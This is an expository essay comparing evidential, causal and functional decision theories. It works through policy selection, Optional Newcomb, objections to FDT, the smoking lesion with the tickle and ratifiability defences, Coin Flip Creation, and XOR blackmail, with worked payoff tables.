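Soares and Fallenstein think the problem arises when an agent waits for an observation and then looks for the best act given what it has seen. They recommend policy selection instead. A policy assigns an act to each possible observation. Before observing anything, the agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility, and it then does whatever that policy assigns to what it observes. Such decision theories are also called "updateless", because the agent chooses its policy without updating on what it has seen.

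They argue that choosing a policy can only help. If it is best to respond to each observation separately, the agent can choose a policy that does so. But an agent who always conditions on its observations can't imitate every policy.

EDT works with policies as well as with acts. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility conditional on its having that policy. With the transparent boxes there are four:

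| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

The first policy is best, so an EDT agent that selects policies takes one box when it sees the million. These are the values FDT gave with q set to 1 or 0. Selecting policies also makes an EDT agent pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer, provided it believes its policy correlates with their predictions.

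EDT therefore fails with the transparent boxes because the agent uses conditional probabilities after looking, when the correlation has gone, and not because it uses them at all. Policy selection makes the EDT agent rich again, but EDT is still open to the charge that it succeeds by accident, because the agent still chooses its policy based on a correlation.

CDT gains less from policy selection. If a CDT agent can adopt a policy before the predictor examines it, the policy causes the prediction, so the agent will choose to one-box. Soares and Fallenstein also describe "retro blackmail", in which the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original program. The agent could still rewrite itself to refuse before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. But this would have no causal effect on what the copy would do, so under CDT the agent has no reason to do it. Soares and Fallenstein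 conclude that agents need two separate changes, one from acts to policies and another from physical acts to the outputs of algorithms.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects policies. They describe the simpler version, which chooses one output at a time, because as far as they can tell the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

### Paying not to look

An EDT agent that can't commit itself to a policy can still get the million by avoiding seeing what is in box B. Isaacs and Levinstein describe this in a case called Optional Newcomb, where box B is opaque again. At t₁, the experimenters say they will reveal its contents unless the agent pays them $1. At t₂, the agent takes one box or both. The predictor, who is highly reliable, has already predicted both decisions and filled box B only if she expected the agent to one-box.

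Suppose that the agent knows it will follow EDT at both times and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. If it doesn't pay, it will learn what is in the box and take both whatever it sees. If it pays, it will still be uncertain at t₂ and will take only box B. At t₁ the values are:

- Pay not to know: 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $989,999
- Find out for free: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

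The agent pays the dollar, and would have paid anything up to $979,000.

This seems to violate a standard principle of economics, that a rational agent should never expect free information to make it worse off. The argument for the principle is that the agent can choose the best act for each thing it might learn. At worst, the best act is always the one it would have chosen anyway, and it loses nothing.

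The argument assumes that looking doesn't change how likely the agent thinks each state is. This assumption fails for an EDT agent in Optional Newcomb, where the probability of a full box is 0.99 if the agent pays and 0.01 if it doesn't. Paying to avoid the information is the best the agent can do at t₁, given how it will choose at t₂. The information would be harmless if the agent could ignore what it learned.

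Isaacs and Levinstein find the case only mildly troubling, because the dollar prevents a later choice that the agent already regards as a mistake. They put more weight on a case of their own in which an EDT agent pays to change its evidence even though no later decision depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, find it alarming that an EDT agent can expect to be worse off for having information, which they think of as a tool that an agent can always decline to use.

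Neither CDT nor FDT recommends paying. A CDT agent will take both boxes whether or not it looks, and paying can't change what is already in box B, so the dollar would be wasted. An FDT agent can take only box B whatever it sees, and that policy is worth $990,000 without the fee.

An EDT agent takes one box when the box is opaque and both when it is transparent, even though it knows before looking that it would prefer both whether it saw the million or an empty box. CDT and FDT agents don't change their answers when they can see inside. In both versions, a CDT agent takes the extra thousand, and an FDT agent facing a full box leaves it. EDT's change of answer is a better objection to it than the complaint that it leaves agents poor, because one can accept the objection without deciding whether one-boxing is correct.

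### Acting against what you can see

Wolfgang Schwarz shares the common view that an agent should take both transparent boxes. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who knows that nothing similar will happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

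The blackmailer in this example is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so an FDT agent could, in rare cases, be blackmailed. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer mistakenly blackmails fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. But an agent who refuses after such a mistake accepts ruin to save a dollar. Schwarz calls the recommendation "insane", though he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

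He also disputes that FDT agents do better, because the answer depends on how we compare them. If the mechanical blackmailer has an error rate of 0.09% and considers 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers, she blackmails all the payers, who lose $10 million between them, and nine of the refusers, who lose $9 million. The refusers do better as a group, but each of those nine would have saved $999,000 by paying.

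Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on the first comparison, and that an engineer might have reason to build one. But he thinks a fairer test of a decision theory is to put agents in the same situation, however they came to be in it, and see which chooses better. CDT agents usually do better on that test. An engineer could also make a CDT agent resist blackmail by giving it enough pride to prefer exposing the blackmailer, whatever the consequences. This agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

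Schwarz thinks FDT agents do worse even on average in one of his cases. A man is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that doing so would make his own life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have the child, although he already exists.

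Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends solely on the agent's behaviour in that dilemma. They could exclude this case because the son's existence depends on what his father did. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist could exclude Newcomb's problem in the same way, since the payoff depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control.

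Another objection appeals to a principle that William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will pay should choose the act that pays most. In MacAskill's example, the agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor simulated the agent beforehand, and would have put no bomb in Left if the simulated agent had taken it. FDT recommends Left on the grounds that there would then have been no bomb. EDT and CDT recommend Right.

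If Guaranteed Payoffs is correct, conditioning on what you see is a strength of EDT. But the principle also forbids paying the driver once you are in the city, so anyone who thinks paying is rational must reject it, however terrible choosing Left looks.

### Replies to the objections

Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the agent should act as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing the blackmail or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction. A commenter on Schwarz's post similarly said that the "you" who receives the letter might be the real person or a hypothetical one in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he is certain he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Taken literally, Soares and Fallenstein's suggestion covers only predictors who run detailed simulations, because a predictor working from notes on paper doesn't create anyone who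 could wonder whether they were real.

A more modest reply is to stop describing these choices as conclusions of decision theory. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* treats them as a way of cooperating with one's past self, and argues that the same recommendations then seem much less strange. On this view, the hitchhiker pays because its earlier self needed a promise that its later self would keep. This fits the hitchhiker well because the agent did make a promise, but it fits the transparent boxes less well if the agent hadn't heard of the predictor before walking in.

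The disagreement may be partly verbal. Everyone agrees that it is better to be the kind of agent who pays the driver, that it would be worth binding yourself to pay, and that paying leaves you $1,000 poorer than walking away. It then seems to matter little whether we call paying rational or an irrational act that comes from a disposition worth having. But an agent holding the blackmail letter still has to decide whether to pay, and a government that threatened nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack still has to decide whether to retaliate when it sees the missiles coming.

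Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, doubt that comparing winnings can show which choice is rational. One-boxers in the original problem ask two-boxers, "why ain't you rich?" Two-boxers can reply, "why ain't you richer?", since every one-boxer left $1,000 behind. Each side's reasons count only by its own standard of rationality. Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude that missing out on money in these problems makes a person look absurd but not irrational. With transparent boxes both sides look worse, because the FDT agent leaves behind money it can see, and the EDT agent usually finds an empty box, as it could have predicted.

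Policy selection has its own difficulty, which is specifying what the agent should pretend not to know. With the transparent boxes, the agent has to use the rules of the game but ignore the contents of box B. The hitchhiker can similarly reason from what it knew in the desert, before the driver decided. But an agent might see the million before hearing about the predictor, so it never knew the rules without also knowing what was in the box. It would have to choose its policy from a state of knowledge it was never in, and "before any observation" doesn't specify which other facts to set aside.

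## The smoking lesion: a correlation with no logical dependence behind it

In the smoking lesion, a problem that Brian Skyrms described in 1980, the act correlates with an outcome that doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure. This reverses the problem with transparent boxes, where the prediction depends on the procedure but no longer correlates with the act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself does no harm. An agent that can't tell whether it has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to it, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

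This description doesn't say how closely smoking goes with the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares's model of an EDT agent assumes that everyone who smokes has it and everyone who refrains lacks it. EDT then gives these values:

- Refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Smoke: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent refrains from smoking, and would do so even if the link were much weaker. If the probability of having the lesion is d higher for smokers than for abstainers, smokers' probability of survival is 0.98d lower. The agent gives up its $1,000 whenever d is above about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point.

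A CDT agent smokes. It has the same chance of having the lesion whatever it does, so smoking leaves it $1,000 better off.

### Renaming Newcomb's problem

The values under EDT are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, with the insight that, after some renaming, one probability distribution can describe both problems:

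| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | Agent refrains |
| Agent takes both boxes | Agent smokes |
| Agent is disposed to take one box | Agent has no lesion |
| Agent is disposed to take both | Agent has the lesion |
| Predictor expects one box | No cancer |
| Predictor expects both boxes | Cancer |
| Box B is full | Agent lives |
| Box B is empty | Agent dies |
| $1,000 in box A | Pleasure of smoking |

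EDT takes only probabilities and utilities as inputs, and these are the same in both columns. An agent that one-boxes because of these inputs must also refrain from smoking. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent must either one-box and refrain from smoking, or two-box and smoke.

FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking. It wasn't the first proposal to do so: Vinci (1988), in *Objective chance, indicative conditionals and decision theory*, defended a theory under which one can be "smart and rich and keep on smoking". An FDT agent can separate the two problems because it uses a graph of dependences as well as a probability distribution:

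- Newcomb's problem: act ← output of the procedure → prediction → contents of box B
- Smoking lesion: output of the procedure → act ← lesion → cancer

A different output from the agent's decision procedure would change the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but in the smoking lesion it would change only the act, because the cancer doesn't depend on a prediction of what the agent will decide. A CDT agent can use the same causal graph for both problems, since its act causes neither the prediction nor the cancer.

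The arrow from the lesion to the act makes FDT's calculation slightly odd. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion determines which of two procedures the agent runs, one for someone who values smoking at $1,000 and one for someone who values it at −$1. The agent can't tell which it is running. Let p be the probability that it has the lesion, and assume that it would refrain if it didn't. The smoking-lover's procedure then has these values for its two outputs:

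- Smoke: p × $11,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000

Smoking is better by p × $1,000. The gain includes the factor p because this procedure controls the act only if the agent has the lesion. The probability of the lesion is the same in both lines.

Yudkowsky has also offered a test that doesn't assume FDT. Someone offers to sell a CDT agent two devices, one that will force it to take one box and one that will force it not to smoke. The first takes effect before the predictor makes her prediction, and the second before the cancer spreads. With a 99% accurate predictor, the agent would pay up to $979,000 for the first device, because the device causes the box to be full. It wouldn't take the second for free, because it would lose the pleasure of smoking and be no less likely to get cancer. So even a CDT agent recognises a difference between the two problems.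 A causal decision theorist can accept this and still two-box when no device is on offer.

### Noticing the craving

Many defenders of EDT deny that it tells anyone to give up smoking in this problem. Their argument is easier to follow with a hypothesis that a real scientist took seriously. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might incline people to smoke and independently make them prone to lung cancer. Jeffrey puts numbers on this in *Decision*. He supposes that 30% of smokers have the bad version of the gene. Of these, 90% will continue smoking and 20% will get cancer. Of the rest, half will continue and 1% will get cancer. For 10,000 smokers deciding whether to quit, this gives:

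| | Continue | Quit |
|---|---|---|
| Bad version of the gene | 2,700, of whom 540 get cancer | 300, of whom 60 get cancer |
| Good version | 3,500, of whom 35 get cancer | 3,500, of whom 35 get cancer |
| Everyone | 6,200, with a cancer rate of 9.3% | 3,800, with a cancer rate of 2.5% |

In the bottom row, continuing is bad news, and quitting is 1.8 units better with Jeffrey's utilities. But within each of the other rows, the cancer rate is the same for both choices, so the gene screens off smoking from cancer. A smoker who knew which version she had would prefer to continue, by 4.2 units with the bad version and 4.96 with the good one.

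Smokers can't see their genes, but they may be able to feel what their genes do to them. The tickle defence relies on this. The "tickle" is any feeling that reliably indicates the hidden cause, such as a craving for cigarettes. Applied to the smoking lesion, the argument is:

1. The lesion influences the choice only by making the agent want to smoke.
2. The agent knows how much it wants to smoke before it decides.
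3. Once it knows this, neither smoking nor refraining tells it anything more about the lesion.
4. The probability of cancer is therefore the same given either act, and EDT agrees with CDT.

An agent that feels the craving and takes it as proof of the lesion has a 1% chance of survival whether or not it smokes, because smoking is no further evidence of the lesion. Smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000, so it smokes.

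The second step is open to dispute, because the usual statement of the problem doesn't specify what the agent can notice. In the forum thread *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, someone asks why the agent can't just check whether it enjoys smoking. It can in some versions of the problem but not in others. Another forum essay, *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, objects that the defence changes the problem by replacing a gene that makes people choose something with a gene that makes them feel an urge. That objection is fair if the gene bypasses the agent's desires, but then it is harder to say what the agent is deciding.

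Ellery Eells tried to generalise the defence. He argued that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through its beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows these needs no special feeling. He called this self-knowledge a "metatickle". David Lewis accepted that the argument works for fully rational agents but thought that decision theory should also guide people who can't tell how strong their desires are before they act. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that every decision theory relies on idealisations. CDT, for instance, requires an agent to weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses, which may be just as hard as knowing its own beliefs and desires.

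### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

Jeffrey tried another repair. As Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains, he introduced ratifiability to deal with acts that are evidence about existing conditions without causing them. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. The test separates making a decision from carrying it out, since something could always intervene in between. If the decision already contains all the evidence about the lesion, performing the act adds none:

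| The agent has decided to | Probability of survival | Value of refraining | Value of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Smoke | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that has decided to refrain would do better to smoke after all, so refraining isn't ratifiable. Smoking is.

The ratifiability test works only if slips between decision and act carry no evidence of their own. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) describes a counterexample due to Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners play the twin's game, but either might slip and do the opposite of what he decided, and their slips tend to occur together. Suppose the payoffs are those of the earlier version of that game, and slips are rare but always happen to both players at once. If the agent decides to defect and does so, its twin probably defects as well, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent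 slips and cooperates, its twin has slipped too, and the agent gets $1,000,000. Cooperating therefore looks better given a decision to defect, so defecting fails the test. Cooperating passes it. Jeffrey later acknowledged that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases".

The metatickle defence has the same problem, because slips don't come from the agent's beliefs or desires and self-knowledge won't reveal them. Eells and Elliott Sober replied that an agent with slips like these isn't in a situation suited to decision theory. Armendt thinks this holds only if the slips are so strong that the agent will do the same thing whatever it decides. An agent that slips one time in a hundred still has a decision to make.

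Armendt also doubts that a correct choice has to be ratifiable. In an example from Eells and William Harper, a very accurate predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose option C:

| | C forecast | C not forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. If the agent has decided on A, then C was probably not forecast and B is better. If it has decided on C, A is better. Armendt, who defends CDT, thinks an agent that starts out more than 50% confident that the predictor forecast C should take A anyway. The ratifiability test also lowers the payoff an EDT agent can expect. Without the test, the agent expects about 1 from A, 3 from B and 4 from C, so it chooses C. With the test, it has to choose B.

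### The price in Newcomb's problem

Relabelled for Newcomb's problem, the table for refraining and smoking shows that only two-boxing is ratifiable. Eells's argument also leads to two-boxing if the predictor relied entirely on the agent's beliefs and desires. Either repair lets an EDT agent smoke without worrying, but the agent then gives up the million. Eells and Jeffrey wanted this result, since they were trying to bring EDT into line with CDT. The repairs don't help anyone who prefers EDT for recommending one-boxing.

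Deliberation might not lead an EDT agent to two-box. Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual change in x, the agent's probability that it will take both boxes. x increases when EDT currently favours taking both boxes and decreases when it favours taking one. The correlation between the act and the contents of the box shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain what it will do.

Suppose the correlation is 3.92x(1 − x), where x is the agent's probability that it will take both boxes. The correlation is then 0.98 when x is a half. EDT favours one box as long as the correlation is above 0.001, so an undecided agent moves towards one-boxing and x falls. When x reaches about 0.03%, the correlation is 0.001 and the two acts are equally good. If x falls any further, taking both boxes looks better and x rises again. The agent is stuck there, nearly sure that it will take one box but with what Skyrms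 called "nagging Eellsian doubts". It becomes certain of two-boxing only if it was more than 99.97% sure of two-boxing to begin with.

Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, answered with a model in which the agent feels pressure to make up its mind and so avoids getting stuck. Huttegger objects that this impatience isn't part of the agent's preferences, so Eells's model amounts to a new decision theory. Huttegger would instead let the agent keep thinking when the two acts tie. As long as the act and the contents of the box are still correlated, the agent may have more to learn about itself. If it keeps learning, the correlation keeps shrinking, and the agent may lean towards one-boxing for a while before becoming certain that it will take both boxes.

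Huttegger's result requires that the agent's choice come entirely from its beliefs, desires and decision rule. An agent that thinks the predictor knows something about it that it can't learn by introspection may still believe its choice is correlated with the prediction, and take one box.

Price wants an agent to one-box and also to ignore the correlation in medical cases. The simple tickle defence may allow this, even though Eells's stronger version doesn't. An agent can notice a craving before it reasons about what to do. But it can't tell from its beliefs and desires what an accurate predictor expected until it has worked out what they lead it to do, just as you can't tell the sum merely from knowing which keys were pressed on two calculators. Until the agent finishes reasoning, taking one box is still evidence of a full box. So if the lesion works through desires the agent can detect,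 an EDT agent could smoke and one-box for much the same reason as an FDT agent.

### Whose correlation is it?

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the smoking lesion is "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If an EDT agent lives in a population of EDT agents, none of them smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. For the problem's probabilities to be right, the agent must live among people who make decisions in some other way, and it must be unaware of both this and its own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares think XOR blackmail is a better argument against EDT, because an EDT agent pays the blackmailer even with perfect self-knowledge.

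Some defenders of EDT see the mistake as selection bias. An agent that refrains because it has read about the lesion isn't typical of people who refrain, most of whom simply don't like smoking. The same mistake can occur in medicine. If doctors give a powerful drug to the sickest patients, those who receive it may die more often even though it helps them. A commenter on *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a forum post defending EDT, worries that patients following the theory would choose treatments based on such misleading correlations. An evidentialist can reply that a decision to treat is evidence of severe illness only if the doctor is responding to signs of it. If this doctor would treat everyone, the death rate among earlier patients is the wrong probability to use.

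*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* argues that what an EDT agent should do depends on what the people in the study knew. In its main medical example, chewing gum is good for you, but people with a dangerous gene tend to chew it. If the subjects knew nothing about the gene, their choices don't show whether someone who abstains for evidential reasons is less likely to have it, and the agent should chew. If they knew as much as the agent does and may have reasoned in the same way, the correlation applies to the agent too, and it should abstain.

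The essay also shows how an overall correlation can be misleading. Suppose there are two buttons. 90% of people with a good gene press the first without thinking, while 10% of people with a bad gene press it because they have reasoned that doing so would be good news. If both genes are equally common, most people who press the first button have the good gene, but anyone who presses it *because it would be good news* has the bad one.

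The essay is less convincing about Newcomb's Soda, a problem from Yudkowsky. Subjects in a blind trial drink one of two sodas. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Subjects win $1,000,000 if they drank the chocolate soda, and $1,000 if they then pick vanilla ice cream, whichever soda they drank. If 90% of subjects pick the flavour that matches their soda, and each soda is equally likely, EDT values chocolate ice cream at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. Yudkowsky points out that the same agent would rather commit itself to vanilla before drinking. An early commitment gives no evidence about which soda it will get, so vanilla is then worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000.

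The essay replies that if all the subjects commit in advance and 90% still match, an EDT agent should commit to chocolate. But the sodas come after the commitments, in a blind trial. If the assignment is random, a 90% match would be an extraordinary coincidence, and the agent would have no reason to expect it to continue.

A commenter on the essay adds that if many subjects followed a decision theory, they would ignore their unconscious desires and the correlation would disappear. The correlation therefore suggests that anyone who does follow one is an exception. The author replies that the soda might affect which decision theory a subject finds convincing.

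An EDT agent should therefore condition on everything it knows, including its own reasons for acting, rather than copy a frequency from a study. This makes the medical cases much weaker objections to EDT. But to decide which frequencies apply to it, the agent needs a view about how the correlation arises, and EDT was supposed to work without one. As Vassend argued, an evidentialist with complete freedom to choose which frequencies apply could reproduce CDT's advice in every case.

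### Coin Flip Creation

*Did EDT get it right all along?* bases its thought experiment, Coin Flip Creation, on a cause that influences the decision theory itself. A perfectly reliable being called Omega offers an agent the usual two boxes and explains how it created the agent. Omega tossed a coin. On heads, it made an agent that would take one box in this problem, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. On tails, it made an agent that would take both, and left the opaque box empty. Omega doesn't reveal how it controlled the choice. It might have installed a decision theory or just added a rule.

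EDT values one box at $1,000,000 and both boxes at $1,000. A CDT agent that gives heads a probability of one half values them at $500,000 and $501,000, so CDT recommends taking both. The post predicts that logical theories such as FDT will agree with CDT, because a coin toss isn't a computation of anyone's decision. The case has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with the coin in place of the lesion, but the post presents it in the hope that one-boxing will appeal even to people who would smoke.

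In a second version, Omega makes the agent in the same way, then simulates its choice and fills the box according to the simulation. One computation now determines both the choice and the contents, so a logical theory should recommend taking one box. The author finds this strange, because the correlation and the payoffs haven't changed, and the coin had already determined the choice that Omega simulates.

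The best objection in the comments imagines six children, three made after a coin lands heads and three after it lands tails. Teachers of CDT, EDT and logical decision theory each bring up one heads child and one tails child. Whatever they are taught, the heads children take one box and get $1,000,000 each, and the tails children take both and get $1,000 each, so every teacher's pupils average $500,500. On this view, crediting EDT with the heads child's luck ignores the tails child who believed in EDT and still took both boxes. The author replies that Omega could have made the tails children unable to find EDT convincing. But this doesn't show that EDT helped the heads children, since Omega would have used the same toss to decide who could believe in EDT and whether to fill the box.

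Some supporters of logical theories would take only one box. One commenter argues that a selfish updateless agent would do so, since the rules guarantee that one-boxers find the million. Another says that a procedure that outputs "one box" can exist only in the heads world, so in choosing its output it also chooses which world it will be in. This argument is reasonable if Omega installs whole decision procedures. To make an agent that will take one box, Omega has to know what the agent's procedure will output, so Omega is a predictor after all. If Omega instead adds a rule that overrides the agent's reasoning, there is no logical dependence, but the agent's reasoning also makes no difference.

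So Coin Flip Creation weakens the smoking lesion as evidence against EDT without vindicating EDT. Smoking seems obviously right when we imagine someone who knows what she enjoys and is free to think it over, and in that case an EDT agent can smoke too. The two theories disagree only if the lesion influences her reasoning in ways she can't detect, and then it is much less obvious what she should do, or whether she is choosing at all.

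The post also considers a quantum coin that lands heads in half of all worlds and tails in the other half. An agent that cares equally about its counterparts in every world has no reason to prefer either choice, even under EDT, because half of the counterparts will be rich whatever it does. One-boxing appeals only to a selfish agent that would like to find out it is one of the rich ones.

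## XOR blackmail: paying for good news

Self-knowledge lets an EDT agent smoke in most versions of the smoking lesion, which makes that problem weak evidence against EDT. Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help, and called it Evidential Blackmail. The victim is again an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. Rumours are circulating about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and the agent gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She also finds out whether there is a scandal. She will send the agent a message asking for $100 million in either of these situations:

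- There is no scandal, and she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving the message.
- There is a scandal, and she predicts that it won't.

The message explains all this but doesn't reveal which situation the agent is in.

Suppose the message arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. An EDT agent therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

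We can work out what this costs by comparing an agent who would pay with one who would refuse, before either hears from the researcher:

- Would pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- Would refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Both agents suffer the scandal equally often. When there is one, the researcher doesn't write to the agent who would pay, and that agent loses the $150 million anyway. The rest of the time, she writes and the agent pays her $100 million.

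### The termite letter

The case is better known in a domestic version called XOR ("exclusive or") blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then writes to the owner asking for $1,000, but only if either the house has termites or the owner will pay on receiving the letter, and not both. An EDT agent pays, because $1,000 is a small price for learning that the house is sound.

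If the chance of termites is 1%, an owner who would pay loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who would refuse loses an average of $10,000.

In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there, and she doesn't threaten to do anything if the owner refuses. In mechanical blackmail, by contrast, paying stops the program from publishing the secret. Yudkowsky also describes how the predictor could make a business of it. She checks the homes of all the EDT agents in town who can afford $1,000, and writes to those without termites. She has little reason to write to anyone who would refuse, though she might send accurate letters to a few refusers who do have termites to improve her reputation with EDT agents, which would give those refusers a useful warning for free.

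### How the letter creates the correlation

Whether a house has termites has nothing to do with whether its owner would send money to a predictor. The two become correlated only because the letter depends on both:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Owner would pay | no letter | letter |
| Owner would refuse | letter | no letter |

The same thing can happen with coins. Suppose someone tosses two coins in another room and rings a bell if they land differently. Learning that one coin landed heads tells you nothing about the other until you hear the bell, after which it tells you that the other landed tails. Neither coin influenced the other, and no common cause made them disagree. The bell is a common effect of the two tosses, and conditioning on a common effect can make independent causes correlated.

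In the lecture *XOR Blackmail*, Melas Kyriazi (2023) draws termites and the owner's policy as separate causes of the letter, with a 10% chance of termites and an owner who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pay. The letter then arrives with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5. Given that it arrives, the chance of termites is 0.05 / 0.5, which is still 10%, so this owner learns nothing about termites from the letter alone. But once she has the letter, the house is sound if the coin toss leads her to pay and infested if it leads her to refuse.

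This is the reverse of the smoking lesion, where a correlation in the whole population may disappear when the agent learns more about itself. With the termite letter, there is no correlation in the whole population, but one appears when the agent receives the letter.

XOR blackmail also combines a logical dependence with a mere correlation. The prediction depends on the owner's decision procedure, as it does in Newcomb's problem, but whether the house has termites does not. EDT treats the owner's response as evidence about both, without distinguishing the dependence from the correlation.

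### A predictor who makes mistakes

A fallible predictor can't honestly promise what the owner will do. In Arbital's version of the letter, she says only what she *predicted*: either the building has termites or she predicted that the owner would pay, but not both. Suppose that she is right about 99% of payers and 99% of refusers, and that 1% of houses have termites. For 10,000 owners of each kind we can expect:

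| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Infested houses that get a letter | 1 | 99 |
| Sound houses that get a letter | 9,801 | 99 |
| Chance of termites, given a letter | 0.01% | 50% |
| Average loss among those who get a letter | $1,102 | $500,000 |
| Average loss among all owners | $10,980 | $10,000 |

An EDT agent holding the letter expects to lose $1,102 if it pays and $500,000 if it refuses, so it pays. With the same chance of termites, EDT recommends paying even if the predictor is much less accurate, as long as she is right more than about 51.3% of the time. Above that accuracy, the probability of termites given payment is more than a tenth of a percentage point lower than the probability given refusal.

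In Evidential Blackmail the researcher has to be far more accurate, because scandals are rare and she asks for two-thirds of the damage. If she were right 99% of the time, the probability of a scandal given the message and a refusal would be only about 28%. Refusing would cost an expected $43 million or so, and an EDT agent would keep its $100 million. She needs to be right more than about 99.8% of the time for the agent to pay.

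### Why knowing yourself doesn't help

The tickle defence can work when the act is a symptom of something the agent can detect in another way. It doesn't help here, because if the predictor is honest and infallible, an owner who receives the letter has termites exactly if she refuses to pay. However much she knows about her desires, or even her source code, the probability of termites is 0 given the letter and payment, and 1 given the letter and refusal, provided that she gives both acts some probability.

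EDT also goes wrong here without the false beliefs that the smoking lesion requires. In a town of EDT agents, everyone who gets a termite letter pays the $1,000 and finds that her house is sound. They lose the money even though their beliefs about the letter are correct.

Ratifiability is harder to assess. Yudkowsky and Soares think the test doesn't help, because an EDT agent pays even when it knows it will pay. This is right if the predictor foresees the act itself, including any last-minute slip. Suppose the owner has decided to pay but slips and refuses. The predictor would have foreseen the slip, so the letter would mean that the house has termites. Paying still looks better by $999,000, so it passes the test.

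The result changes if the predictor foresees only the owner's decision, not whether she carries it out. If she has decided to pay, the letter means that the house is sound, and failing to pay by mistake would save her $1,000. If she has decided to refuse, the letter means that the house has termites, and paying would waste another $1,000. So only refusing is ratifiable. But on the same assumption, only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, so an evidentialist who relies on ratifiability to avoid paying the $1,000 must also give up the million.

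Yudkowsky and Soares see only one way to stop an EDT agent from paying, which is to make the agent certain that it won't pay. Paying then has probability zero, so EDT can't assign it a value. They borrow a reply from James Joyce that a theory can't be the correct account of rational choice if it works reliably only after someone else has identified the best act and convinced the agent that it will choose that act.

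### Two reasons for refusing

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. A CDT agent reasons that the house either already has termites or doesn't, and that paying costs $1,000 either way. If the agent knows it will refuse, it can infer from the letter that the house is infested, but this doesn't give it a reason to pay.

An FDT agent does think that its decision makes a difference, though not to the termites. If its procedure outputs "pay", the predictor writes when the house is sound. If its procedure outputs "refuse", she writes when it is infested. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the two values as follows, where t is the probability of termites:

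- Pay: −$1,001,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t)
- Refuse: −$1,000,000 × t

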